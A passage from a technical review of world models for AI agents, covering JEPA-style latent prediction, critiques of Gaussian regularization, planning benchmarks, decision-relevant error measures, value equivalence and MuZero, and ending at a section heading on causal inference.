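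Balestriero and LeCun prove that Gaussian encodings minimize the worst-case error on later tasks when nobody knows what the tasks will be. If encodings vary ten times as much in one direction as in another, distinctions along the direction with less variation will be harder to learn from few examples, and some task will depend on them. This reasoning has the same weakness as Bennett's argument for weak hypotheses, because the tasks people care about are not arbitrary. An encoder might do better by giving more variation to the distinctions that matter often.

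Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found problems with both the test and its target. They constructed batches of 256 encodings with 64 numbers each, confined them to 32 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. The test accepted 90% of these half-collapsed batches as Gaussian. It accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions.

Larger batches helped, but checking more directions did not. If the encodings fill only r of d dimensions, their spread varies from one direction to another, with variance 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). The random variation in a batch of N encodings is about 2/N. When the encodings fill 48 of 64 dimensions, the variance across directions is 0.010. This is hardly larger than the random variation in a batch of 256, which is 0.008. In a batch of 1,024, the random variation falls to 0.002, and the test rejects the batch.

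The prediction loss also pushes encodings away from a Gaussian distribution, in which an encoding's length is independent of its direction. Das and Chaudhari show that an image contributes to the loss in proportion to ρ²D, where ρ is the length of its encoding and D measures how much its crops disagree. Suppose a clear image has D = 0.1, an ambiguous one has D = 0.4, and one encoding must have length 1 and the other length 2. If the ambiguous image gets the shorter encoding, the sum of ρ²D is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the clear image gets it, the sum is 1.7. Training therefore gives ambiguous images shorter encodings.

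In a test on 100 ImageNet categories, SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. A regularizer that enforced the Gaussian shape more closely reached 80.0%, but dropping the requirement that length and direction be independent raised this to 81.0%. The final version of the method, PolarReg, beat LeJEPA and its variants by 1.8 points on the full ImageNet. So preventing collapse helps, but a perfect Gaussian is probably the wrong target for natural images.

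### V-JEPA 2

The largest test of LeCun's idea on video is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained at Meta in two stages. In the first stage, the model learned to predict the encodings of hidden parts of the picture in more than a million hours of internet video. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produced the target encodings. The encoder had up to a billion parameters and received no information about actions.

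The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. This predictor used the robot's actions to predict the encoding of the next frame. To plan, the system encoded a picture of the goal and searched for actions whose predicted outcome had a similar encoding. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, without reward or training for these tasks. However, it needed pictures of intermediate goals, so a person had already done part of the planning.

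V-JEPA 2 was also tested on predicting what people in kitchen videos would do next. Its score of 39.7, based on how often the right action was among five guesses, was 44% higher than the previous record. The first stage had therefore preserved information about human activity as well as moving objects.

The latent loss's contribution to this success is harder to determine. Increasing the data set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point, and enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5 points. In a separate comparison, selecting the YouTube videos that most resembled smaller, curated collections raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Assran and colleagues observe that video-generating models had achieved only limited results in robot planning, perhaps because generating every imagined future takes so much computing.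 Those models also differed in size and data, so their results do not isolate the effect of predicting pixels.

### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, allows a more controlled comparison. Maes and colleagues trained an encoder and a predictor together from raw images, with a loss that adds SIGReg to the squared prediction error. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It compresses each 224 × 224-pixel frame into 192 numbers.

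In Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the model learned from 20,000 recorded episodes without rewards. Its planner starts with 300 random action sequences, runs them through the model and keeps the 30 whose predicted end states are closest to the encoding of the goal image. It then draws new sequences similar to those and repeats the process up to 30 times. The search takes less than a second and is up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, which represents each frame with about 200 times as many vectors.

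| Model | Protection against collapse | Success in Push-T |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | SIGReg | 96% |
| DINO-WM | Frozen encoder | 92% |
| LeWorldModel with added pixel reconstruction | SIGReg and reconstruction | 86% |
| PLDM | Variance and covariance penalties | 78% |

Each figure averages three training runs, all tested on the same 50 starting positions. The four-point gap between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM corresponds to two positions out of 50, so the two models are about equally good. PLDM's disadvantage depends partly on the planner. With a planner that follows gradients instead of sampling, LeWorldModel succeeded 84% of the time and PLDM 80%.

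The most relevant comparison is between LeWorldModel with and without reconstruction. Requiring the encoding to hold enough detail to redraw the picture lowered success by ten points, as LeCun would expect if that detail takes up room in the encoding. The evidence is modest, since the results with reconstruction varied by 7.5 points between runs. Other small changes mattered as much. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training, lowered success to 78%, and a larger predictor lowered it to 87%. The drop with reconstruction may therefore have occurred because the remaining settings better suited the version without it.

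Maes and colleagues also tested what information the encoder keeps. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, a probe recovered the cube's position almost perfectly but could hardly recover the rotation of the arm's gripper (a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.92 for DINO-WM). The model had dropped visible information that another task could require. DINO-WM did slightly better on this task, though its encoder's much broader training could also explain that.

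In another test, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when objects jumped to random places in the middle of a video, but did not rise significantly when an object changed color. Ignoring color is useful for pushing blocks, but it would be dangerous for driving a car, which requires telling a red light from a green one.

LeWorldModel did worse than both competing models in the simplest environment, where a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is the cause, because it pushes the encodings to spread over 192 dimensions when two coordinates describe the dot completely. SIGReg seems to need data with enough variety to fill the space. However, probes recovered the dot's position as accurately from LeWorldModel as from PLDM, so the problem may be in the predictor or the planner.

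### The case for predicting observations

Xing and colleagues published the most detailed objection to JEPA in July 2025, a few months before LeJEPA. They argue that a loss on encodings does not tie the model to the observable world, and they would add a decoder, Dec, that turns the predicted encoding back into an observation. With o for the current observation and o′ for the next one, the two losses are

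L_latent = ‖ Pred(Enc(o), a) − Enc(o′) ‖

L_gen = ‖ Dec(Pred(Enc(o), a)) − o′ ‖

They first argue that L_latent allows collapse, because a constant encoding minimizes it. Such an encoding cannot minimize L_gen if the data contain different outcomes that a better model could tell apart, because the decoder would produce the same picture every time. They add that the regularizers that prevent collapse are hard to tune and understand.

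They also offer a theorem that L_latent ≤ L_gen + ε, where ε is the error from decoding an encoding and re-encoding the result. They conclude that a model can have a low latent loss and still make mistakes that the generative loss would penalize. Finally, nobody can look at a predicted encoding and check whether it makes sense.

A JEPA trained on the prediction loss alone can collapse, but researchers add some protection against this. The complaint about tuning applies more to PLDM than to LeWorldModel, whose success rate stayed above 80% as λ ranged from 0.01 to 0.2. Still, Das and Chaudhari found that LeJEPA's accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories varied by up to 7.7 points with λ. SIGReg can also miss partial collapse. Training with a decoder rules out a constant encoding but doesn't guarantee a good one. Ha and Schmidhuber's vision network learned by reconstructing pixels and still lost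 the road tiles that its agent needed.

The theorem needs the extra condition that the encoder does not stretch distances. Suppose an encoder multiplies a one-number observation by ten and the decoder divides by ten. Then ε is zero, but a prediction that is off by 1 in the observation is off by 10 in the encoding, so the latent loss is ten times the generative loss.

A simple example supports the conclusion without the theorem. If an encoder records a ball's position but not its color, the latent loss can be zero even though the decoder must guess the color, often wrongly. Xing and colleagues consider omitting the color a defect, while LeCun considers such omissions the purpose of the design. Who is right depends on whether any future task involves the color. A general agent cannot know this in advance, so the objection is stronger for general intelligence than for a robot with one job.

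Researchers can partly inspect encodings by training a separate decoder to turn them into pictures. Maes and colleagues did this for LeWorldModel without letting the decoder influence the model. The pictures showed the layout of the scene correctly but blurred details such as the angle of the robot's gripper, so researchers could see some of what was missing from the encodings.

Xing and colleagues propose an alternative to JEPA, a world model called PAN that predicts at several levels. A diffusion model would handle fine sensory detail, a token predictor would handle learned symbols, and a language model would reason about longer plans. On a mountaineering expedition, the language model might choose the route while the diffusion model predicts whether a foothold will bear weight. A decoder would compare the combined prediction with what the climber's sensors recorded next. Xing and colleagues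 left PAN's results to a later publication, so their paper does not test whether the generative loss works better in practice.

The two sides disagree less about planning than about training. Xing and colleagues want world models to learn from pixel space but not to operate in it. *Imagine, Don't Narrate* provides some support for this distinction from a different field. It studies simulated conversations in which hidden factors such as trust change over time. Three generative language models learned internally how these factors developed, but when they wrote out the imagined conversation, 89% to 100% of the signal had disappeared after five steps. The models had learned the dynamics from a loss on observations, and the signal was lost when they turned their predictions back into text. This favors planning with encodings but is not an argument against learning from observations.

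### From the next token to the next state

A combination of the two kinds of loss may therefore work better than either alone. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) places language models and JEPA on one spectrum and rejects the idea that researchers must choose between them. Formally, a language model is already a world model whose state is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token. This definition doesn't show that the model knows anything about the world, since adding a token to a text takes no such knowledge. Dubois relies instead on evidence such as Othello-GPT, which predicted tokens but represented a board internally.

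Dubois identifies three methods between the two ends:

| What the model predicts | Training data | What developers give up |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | About 10¹³ tokens of text | – |
| Several future tokens | The same text | Almost nothing |
| A summary of the later text | The same text, with some preprocessing | Little |
| Its own next internal state | The same text | Some of the transformer's suitability for the task |
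| The encoding of a future observation after an action (JEPA) | About 10⁹ samples with recorded actions | Text-scale data and a proven architecture |

Multi-token prediction adds output layers that predict several tokens at once, which makes some shortcuts harder. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, training gave the network each previous step, so it could look up the next one from it. A network that has to predict two steps together is not given the first before it predicts the second. Dubois cites a 15% improvement on a programming test. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that losses on tokens, even over several steps, give developers limited control over how the internal representation develops.

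Future-summary prediction trains a model to predict a longer stretch of text in less detail. For instance, an extra output predicts which words will occur later but not their order. A model writing a proof could then score well by predicting which theorem it will need, without predicting the exact sentence. Dubois reports gains in mathematics and reasoning for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

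In next-latent prediction, a transformer predicts its own next internal state, as in the earlier experiment that produced a better map of Manhattan. Because the target is an encoding, collapse is possible in principle. But the network also has to predict tokens, which it could not do if all its internal states were the same. The token loss thus guards against collapse, as Xing and colleagues want a decoder to do. However, transformers suit discrete tokens better than continuous vectors, so developers have to adapt the output layers.

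*LLM-JEPA* (Huang, 2026) also adds a JEPA-style loss to language models. Training with this loss outperformed standard training by a significant margin for models from four families, on data sets that included school mathematics and database queries.

According to Dubois, the last step to JEPA is the hardest because training then requires records of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. The gap between 10¹³ tokens and 10⁹ samples is smaller than it looks, since a video frame contains far more information than a token. V-JEPA 2 also shows that most of the learning can take place without recorded actions. Its first training stage used more than a million hours of ordinary video and no actions, and its second used less than 62 hours of recordings that included a robot's actions. Dubois describes the model as treating each change of frame as an implicit action, but neither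 stage did this.

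## Judging a world model by the decisions it supports

Losses on tokens, pixels and encodings all compare a prediction with what happened, regardless of what an agent will do with the prediction. Some researchers therefore judge a world model by how well an agent acts when it plans with that model.

Suppose two world models for a delivery robot each predict the distance to an obstacle, in meters, and the brightness of the background. The first has a squared error of 0.01 on distance and 0.99 on brightness, and the second has 0.81 and 0.19. Both errors total 1.00, so the models tie on total squared error. But the first model's distance predictions are typically off by 0.1 meters and the second's by 0.9. If the robot leaves a margin of half a meter, it can brake in time only with the first model.

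### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. They point out that an agent with a learned world model solves two separate optimization problems:

Training: choose θ to maximize Σ log p(s′ | s, a; θ)

Control: choose actions to maximize E[ Σ r(s, a) ]

The first line is the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, which does not include the reward r. The second is the reward that the planner expects according to the model. Engineers have long fitted models by maximizing likelihood, but they usually collected plentiful data from the whole range of states first. A learning agent tries to learn from little data, most of it from the paths it takes toward its goal, so its model is accurate for some states and poor for others.

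Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They compared each model's likelihood with the average reward a planner earned using it over ten trials. When they measured likelihood on recordings of expert performance, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. The relationship weakened as the data covered more of the possible states, and data that covered all of them showed no clear trend. Likelihood apparently predicts reward better when researchers measure it in the situations a good agent will encounter.

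In the pole task, the planner's reward peaked at a very different point in training from where validation loss was lowest. Selecting the version of the model with the lowest loss would therefore have missed the best one for control.

In another test, the researchers took a model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that a model can score well on the loss and still earn a low reward. The test doesn't measure how often this happens, because ordinary training does not search for bad models in this way.

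As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near an expert's path. The agent then learned to balance the pole from less data. However, the method requires knowing a good path in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find. Models trained only on points very close to the path did worse, because they had not learned what happens when the agent strays from it.

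### Errors that affect the choice

Four studies from the autumn of 2026 examined which prediction errors harm planning. The earliest, *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026), varied where a model's errors fall while keeping their total the same. In a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter to the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a color, a signal that alternates between 0 and 1, and two moving objects.

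The researchers define decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE) as

DRPE = E[ (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)² ]

Here ŝₜⱼ is the predicted value of number j after t steps, sₜⱼ is its true value, and H is the number of steps, which was ten. The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are zero for anything that does not affect the decision. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the total error. For the delivery robot, a weight of 1 on distance gives the two models DRPEs of 0.01 and 0.81.

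The study covered 55 world models. Wang, Fan and Huang made 48 of them by adding random noise to the true rules, and the other seven were neural networks. The rank correlation between error and the planner's success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE, where −1 would mean that a larger error always goes with less success. Two of the noisy models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152, but planning succeeded 97% of the time with one, which had noise only on the irrelevant numbers, and 37% of the time with the other.

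Part of this result follows from the design. The planner used only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the others could not change its choices. The researchers also varied the two kinds of noise independently, which kept the correlation with total error low. Less obviously, small errors in position did no harm until they approached half a grid cell, because the planner rounded each position to the nearest cell.

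The seven neural networks were a harder test, and neither measure ranked them reliably. One network, whose loss left out the irrelevant numbers, had the lowest DRPE of the seven, 0.011, but planning with it succeeded only 4% of the time. When its predictions were used as inputs for further predictions, they drifted away from anything in its training data.

Another network learned from random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small. But when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying", and the door opened only if that value was above 0.5. The planner therefore treated the goal as unreachable and never succeeded. Of the seven networks, the one trained with extra weight on key pickups and door openings succeeded most often, at 79%. Equal weights gave 75%, a difference within the margin of error.

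*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a world model, written as a program, that lacked a rule the tests never triggered. The program was correct to within 10⁻⁹ everywhere the researchers tested it, but an agent that planned with it earned almost none of the available reward. Reweighting the loss cannot recover a rule from data that contain no example of it, so the paper recommends changing the test situations.

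DRPE also requires knowing what is relevant. In the grid world, a list of the six relevant numbers worked as well as finely graded weights, but an attempt to estimate the weights from data failed. In a model that predicts encodings, no such list exists, because a single number in the encoding may mix the position of an object with the color of the wall.

### Errors shared by all the options

One part of the error can be separated without knowing what the numbers mean. A planner compares candidate actions from the same starting state, so an error that is the same for all of them often makes no difference. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, use this to split the error of latent world models. Let zⱼ be the encoding of the true outcome of candidate j, pⱼ the model's prediction of it, and z̄ and p̄ their averages over K candidates. Then

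(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right is the center error, which all candidates share. The second is the response error, which concerns the differences between candidates.

For example, suppose one action leaves a block at position 0, another moves it to 1, and the goal is at 10. A model that predicts 3 and 4 has a squared error of 9, all center error, and the planner correctly picks the second action. A model that predicts 1 and 0 has a squared error of only 1, all response error, but the planner picks the wrong action. Center error can also lead the planner to the wrong action when the goal is close. If the goal were at 1, the planner using the model that predicts 3 and 4 would pick the first action, because 3 is closer to 1 than 4 is.

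Min and colleagues tested four kinds of world model on Push-T and three other simulated tasks: moving a dot between two rooms (TwoRoom), positioning a jointed arm (Reacher) and moving a cube with a robot (Cube). They ran 300 candidate action sequences in the simulator from each of 256 starting states per task. This gave them the true outcomes, which they could use to correct one part of the error and leave the other.

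Center error was clearly larger than response error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the response error improved both the ranking of the candidates and the quality of the top 30 more than correcting only the center error did. The other combinations gave no clear answer on at least one measure. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, correcting the center error worked better on two tasks, so the better correction depends on the setting.

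Training on squared error can also make a model understate what actions do. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between candidates relative to the true ones, and let c measure how well their directions agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. The response error, relative to the size of the true differences, is then

(1 − c²) + (g − c)²

If c is 0.3, predicting differences of the correct size (g = 1) gives a squared error of 1.40, while shrinking them to g = 0.3 gives 0.91. Blurring the picture of the ball on a ridge lowers the squared error in the same way. In Push-T, further training with squared error reduced g from 0.71 to 0.25 for predictions 20 steps ahead, without clearly improving their direction.

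Better predictions do not help if the encoding is unsuitable for the planner. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, the distance between a candidate's predicted encoding and the goal's encoding had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true distance to the goal. Replacing the predictions with encodings of the true outcomes raised the correlation to 0.98. On Cube, however, the correlation stayed near zero even with the true outcomes, for all five kinds of model tested.

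Min and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel with six objectives, in 72 runs. Some of the objectives reduced the response error, but the researchers could not confirm that any of them made planning more successful than ordinary training of the same length.

### Wrong actions with lower prediction error

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in October, in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*. They kept the starting point and outcome of a recorded transition fixed and altered the action slightly in the direction that lowered the model's prediction error. If the starting encoding and the action fully determine the outcome, a perfect model has zero error for the recorded action, so no altered action can lower the error.

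In two kinds of trained model, altered actions scored lower than the recorded ones. The researchers checked 10,000 transitions in each of four environments, then ran a sample of the altered actions in the simulator. In every environment, the outcomes differed on average from the recorded ones. A planner given the recorded outcome as its goal would have ranked an altered action that missed the goal above the recorded action that reached it.

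Some of this is unavoidable because, unless a prediction is exact, a small enough step down the error gradient will almost always reduce the error. Larger alterations are more informative. They reduced the error less often, but still did so in a substantial share of cases in several settings, and their outcomes were further from the recorded ones.

Wang, Gao and colleagues turned the test into an extra term in the loss. If E(a) is the prediction error for the recorded action and E(â) the error for the altered one, the term is

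max( 0, average of [ E(a) − E(â) ] )

where the average runs over a batch of transitions. If the recorded actions have an average error of 0.04 and the altered ones 0.01, the penalty is 0.03. Adding it to LeWorldModel raised success from 67% to 72% on Reacher, from 59% to 65% on Cube and from 81% to 83% on Push-T. The largest gain, from 82% to 96%, came with a different model on a stricter version of TwoRoom that rules out shortcuts through the wall.

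The smaller gains are uncertain because each figure comes from a single trained model, tested with five random seeds for the planner, and the researchers tuned the penalty's two settings separately for each environment. Min and colleagues used three training runs per objective and failed to confirm an improvement, although their objectives were different.

### Separating the model's errors from the planner's

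A failed plan can result from bad predictions or from a bad way of scoring them. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, published a way to tell them apart in November. They divide regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice available. Let q be the final distance from the goal. If the planner picks candidate j, would have picked k with perfect predictions, and the best candidate was m, then

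qⱼ − qₘ = (qⱼ − qₖ) + (qₖ − qₘ)

A plan's regret is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best plan. Part of the regret is due to the world model and the rest to the planner's objective. Suppose the chosen plan leaves a cube 6 cm from its target, a plan made with perfect predictions would leave it 3 cm away, and the best plan would leave it 1 cm away. The regret is 5 cm, of which 3 cm comes from the model and 2 cm from the objective.

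To measure both parts, Lu and colleagues ran 128 candidate plans from each starting state in the simulator. They continued training LeWorldModel on four tasks and DINO-WM on two, with three recipes for each combination, which gave 18 configurations. Prediction error fell in all 18, but on the development data the choice of plans improved significantly in only seven. One recipe for DINO-WM on Push-T and another for LeWorldModel on Cube both reduced prediction error by 23%. The Push-T recipe closed half of the gap between the original model's choices and those that perfect predictions would have produced, but the Cube recipe did not improve the choices.

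Lu and colleagues explain the difference by what can change a planner's choice. If every candidate's predicted cost rises by the same amount, or all the costs double, the cheapest candidate stays the same. They define the decision-relevant residual (DRR) as the error that remains after the best adjustment of this kind:

DRR = min over a > 0 and b of maxₖ | a ĉₖ + b − cₖ |

Here ĉₖ is the predicted cost of candidate k, and cₖ is its cost when the planner scores the true outcome. If the true costs are 2, 4 and 7 and the predicted costs are 12, 14 and 17, subtracting 10 from each prediction makes them match, so the DRR is zero. The true cost of the chosen candidate can exceed the lowest true cost by at most twice the DRR, because after the adjustment the predicted costs of the chosen candidate and the best candidate are each off by at most the DRR.

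Across the 18 configurations, the improvement in choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the reduction in a version of the DRR and 0.61 with the reduction in prediction error. For the measure Lu and colleagues had named in advance, how often the model ranks two candidates correctly, the correlation was 0.73. The 18 results are not independent, since they come from only six pairs of model and task.

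A planner that picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost tends to pick one whose cost the model has underestimated. If 100 candidates are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen candidate's cost will be underestimated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited its model's errors in a similar way when it learned to make simulated fireballs vanish. Decision-aligned selection, a proposed remedy, leaves training unchanged. It puts the costs predicted by three separately trained models on a common scale, averages them so that errors specific to one model partly cancel, and adds a penalty where the models disagree.

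With LeWorldModel on Push-T, planning with three models instead of one raised the success rate from 89.6% to 92.0%. A single model that could consider three times as many candidates reached only 89.3%, so the extra computing did not explain the gain. But the average gain over nine comparisons planned in advance was only 0.5 percentage points. Success was already close to its maximum on most tasks, which left little room for improvement. The method triples the computing needed for planning, and it cannot remove errors that all three models share or correct a poor objective.

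The studies by Lu and Min disagree somewhat about the main cause of wrong choices. For the original models, Lu and colleagues attributed more wrong choices to prediction than to the objective on every task, including Cube. Min and colleagues found that on Cube the planner's score was uninformative even with perfect predictions. Both results could be correct, because Min and colleagues judged the ranking of all the candidates and the quality of the top 30, while Lu and colleagues checked whether the single chosen plan was nearly the best.

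### Value equivalence

These measurements diagnose models that learned by prediction. Another approach is to use decisions in the training loss itself. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value function gives the total future reward to expect from each state. Many planning methods calculate values by starting with a guess v and repeatedly applying the Bellman update:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

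The update replaces the value of state s with the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state s′. The policy π chooses the action a, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a world model only needs to get these updates right. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

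T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

where T_π is the update under one model and T̃_π the update under the other.

Suppose a robot leaving a hallway is equally likely to end up in the kitchen or the office. It earns no reward on the way, and both rooms have a value of 10. A model that always predicts the kitchen is wrong half the time, but its update is 10γ, the same as the true update, so it is value equivalent. If V also includes a second function that gives the kitchen a value of 10 and the office a value of 0, the true update for that function is 5γ but the model's is 10γ, so the model is no longer value equivalent.

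Each additional policy or function can only shrink the set of acceptable models. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of acceptable transition models has at most

|S| ( |S||A| − mk )

dimensions. A world with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 combinations of state and action, each with 9 free probabilities, so a model has 360 free numbers. Two policies and five functions limit the acceptable models to 300 dimensions, and four policies and five functions limit them to 200. With four policies and ten functions the limit is zero, which leaves only the true model.

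The matching loss sums the differences between the two sides of the equation over all the chosen policies and functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model's capacity is limited, the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent, even if some model of the same size is. Similarly, squared error on pixels favored the model that predicted the swaying leaves better but misplaced the ball.

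Grimm and colleagues limited the size of the models and trained them either by value equivalence or by maximum likelihood. The tasks were navigating four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. Value-equivalent models led to better policies on all three, especially when the models were very restricted.

A requirement that covers all functions is stricter than planning needs. Some function will assign a value to the pattern on the wallpaper, so the model has to predict the wallpaper too. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that the model give each policy its correct value function:

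ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

If the wallpaper never affects reward, no policy's value depends on it, and the model can predict anything about it. Many different models can satisfy this condition even when Π contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that satisfying the condition is enough for planning. If a model gives the correct values for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, then a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. One model that met the condition for a four-room maze allowed diagonal moves that the real maze did not, but its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value.

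### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known practical system of this kind. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without a built-in simulator of their rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the 2019 paper that introduced MuZero, describes three learned functions:

- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) turns the observations so far into an internal state.
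- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) predicts the reward and the next internal state after action aᵏ.
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) predicts which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

To choose a move, MuZero applies g repeatedly to build a tree of possible futures. It uses p to decide which branches to extend and v to score them. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, MuZero does not learn to reconstruct observations, only to predict rewards, values and improved policies. Leaving out the part for policies, Grimm and colleagues write a simplified version of its loss as

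Σₖ [ (Vₜ₊ₖ − vᵏ)² + (rₜ₊ₖ − rᵏ)² ]

where rₜ₊ₖ is the reward that arrived k steps later, and Vₜ₊ₖ is an estimate of value based on later rewards and a later search. The internal state cannot collapse to a constant if rewards differ between situations, because it would then predict the same reward everywhere. But it can omit anything that has no bearing on these predictions.

In the Atari game Alien, with starting positions taken from human play, MuZero scored 713,387 points, compared with 17,732 for an earlier system called Ape-X and 6,371 for a human. But in Bank Heist, MuZero scored 962, less than Ape-X's 1,201.

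The theory explains only part of this success. Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing MuZero's loss also reduces a bound on the error in proper value equivalence, but only for MuZero's current policy. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies. They therefore stored some of MuZero's past policies and trained the model to predict their values correctly too. This improved the median Atari score by a small but significant amount over 500 million frames of play.

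*What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies it had not encountered, as one would expect from training on a single policy. This limited how much planning could improve on the current policy. The predicted probabilities p reduced the problem by steering the search toward actions for which the model was more accurate. A high score in a game is therefore weak evidence that the model would support a different way of playing. TD-MPC2 similarly earned high rewards despite poor long-range predictions.

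### When the goal changes

A model trained for one reward can also fail when the reward changes. Wang, Fan and Huang added a second task to their grid world, in which the previously irrelevant color determined which of two destinations was the goal. The other destination was a hazard that ended the episode with a penalty. They compared a model that had noise on the color with one that had the same amount of noise on the alternating signal. In the original task, planning succeeded 97% of the time with either model. In the new task, success fell to 82% with noise on the color and stayed at 97% with noise on the signal. The model with noise on the color had the lower total error, 0.310 compared with 0.333. Training for value equivalence on the original task would have allowed a model to drop the color.

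Training on more rewards makes the model keep more information. Under a fixed policy, let P be the table of true probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The values then satisfy v = r + γPv, which gives

v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. If a model gives the correct values for every possible reward r, its own table must equal P. Repeating this for policies that always take the same action fixes every transition probability in the world. A model that supports every possible goal is therefore a perfect predictor, which also has the lowest possible cross-entropy. The theorem that broadly capable agents contain world models points in the same direction.

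This supports the reply that prediction loss is safer when future tasks are unknown. Prediction loss is also practical because ordinary text and video contain plenty of events to predict but no reward signal. Even systems with a fixed reward can benefit from prediction. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), EfficientZero extends MuZero with a loss that measures how well the model predicts its own next internal state.

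However, the two criteria select the same model only if it can be perfect. A model of limited size has to be wrong about something, and using prediction loss to determine its errors favors some future tasks over others. In the video of the ball and the tree, a pixel loss gives the leaves 250 times the weight of the ball, which makes sense only if future tasks are likely to depend mostly on the leaves. Even someone who does not know a robot's future tasks can reasonably expect many of them to involve solid objects and few to involve the exact position of each leaf.

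Training a model only for decisions can work poorly even when the task stays the same. The network that ignored the irrelevant numbers, for example, succeeded 4% of the time. It therefore seems better to train mainly by prediction on broad data, and then use the quality of decisions to choose between models or adjust them. The decisions should come from many different tasks and cover rare events such as picking up the key. Someone still has to choose those tasks, and no finite list will cover everything a general agent may have to do.

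## What acting in the world adds: interventions, varied goals and curiosity

Most of the world models described so far learned from recordings that someone else made. An agent also needs to know what will happen if it changes something. Recordings of a world that nobody interfered with can be insufficient to determine this, however many there are.

### Cause and effect at equal loss

Suppose two variables, X and Y, each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and they agree 90% of the time. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or a hidden factor may cause both. The hidden factor could be a coin flip that X and Y each copy with a probability of about 0.947.

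All three explanations give every combination of X and Y the same probability. They therefore have the same cross-entropy, 1.018 nats per pair, on any amount of data. They disagree about interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside:

| Explanation | Loss per pair | Probability that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Probability that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.018 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
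| Y causes X | 1.018 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 1.018 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A falling barometer helps people forecast storms, but pushing its needle down does not cause a storm. In standard notation, P(Y | X = 1) is the probability of Y when X is observed to be 1, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the probability of Y when X is set to 1. The first probability is the same under all three explanations.

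Preferring short descriptions would not help here, because the first two explanations contain the same numbers with the names swapped. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the direction of causation generally cannot be recovered from such data without further assumptions, such as about the form of the noise. Knowing which variable changes first rules out one direction, but a hidden factor could still affect one and then the other.

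A few experiments can distinguish between causal explanations that unlimited observation cannot tell apart. If someone sets X to 1 ten times and Y is 1 in nine of those trials, the result is about 40 times as probable if X causes Y as under either alternative explanation.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

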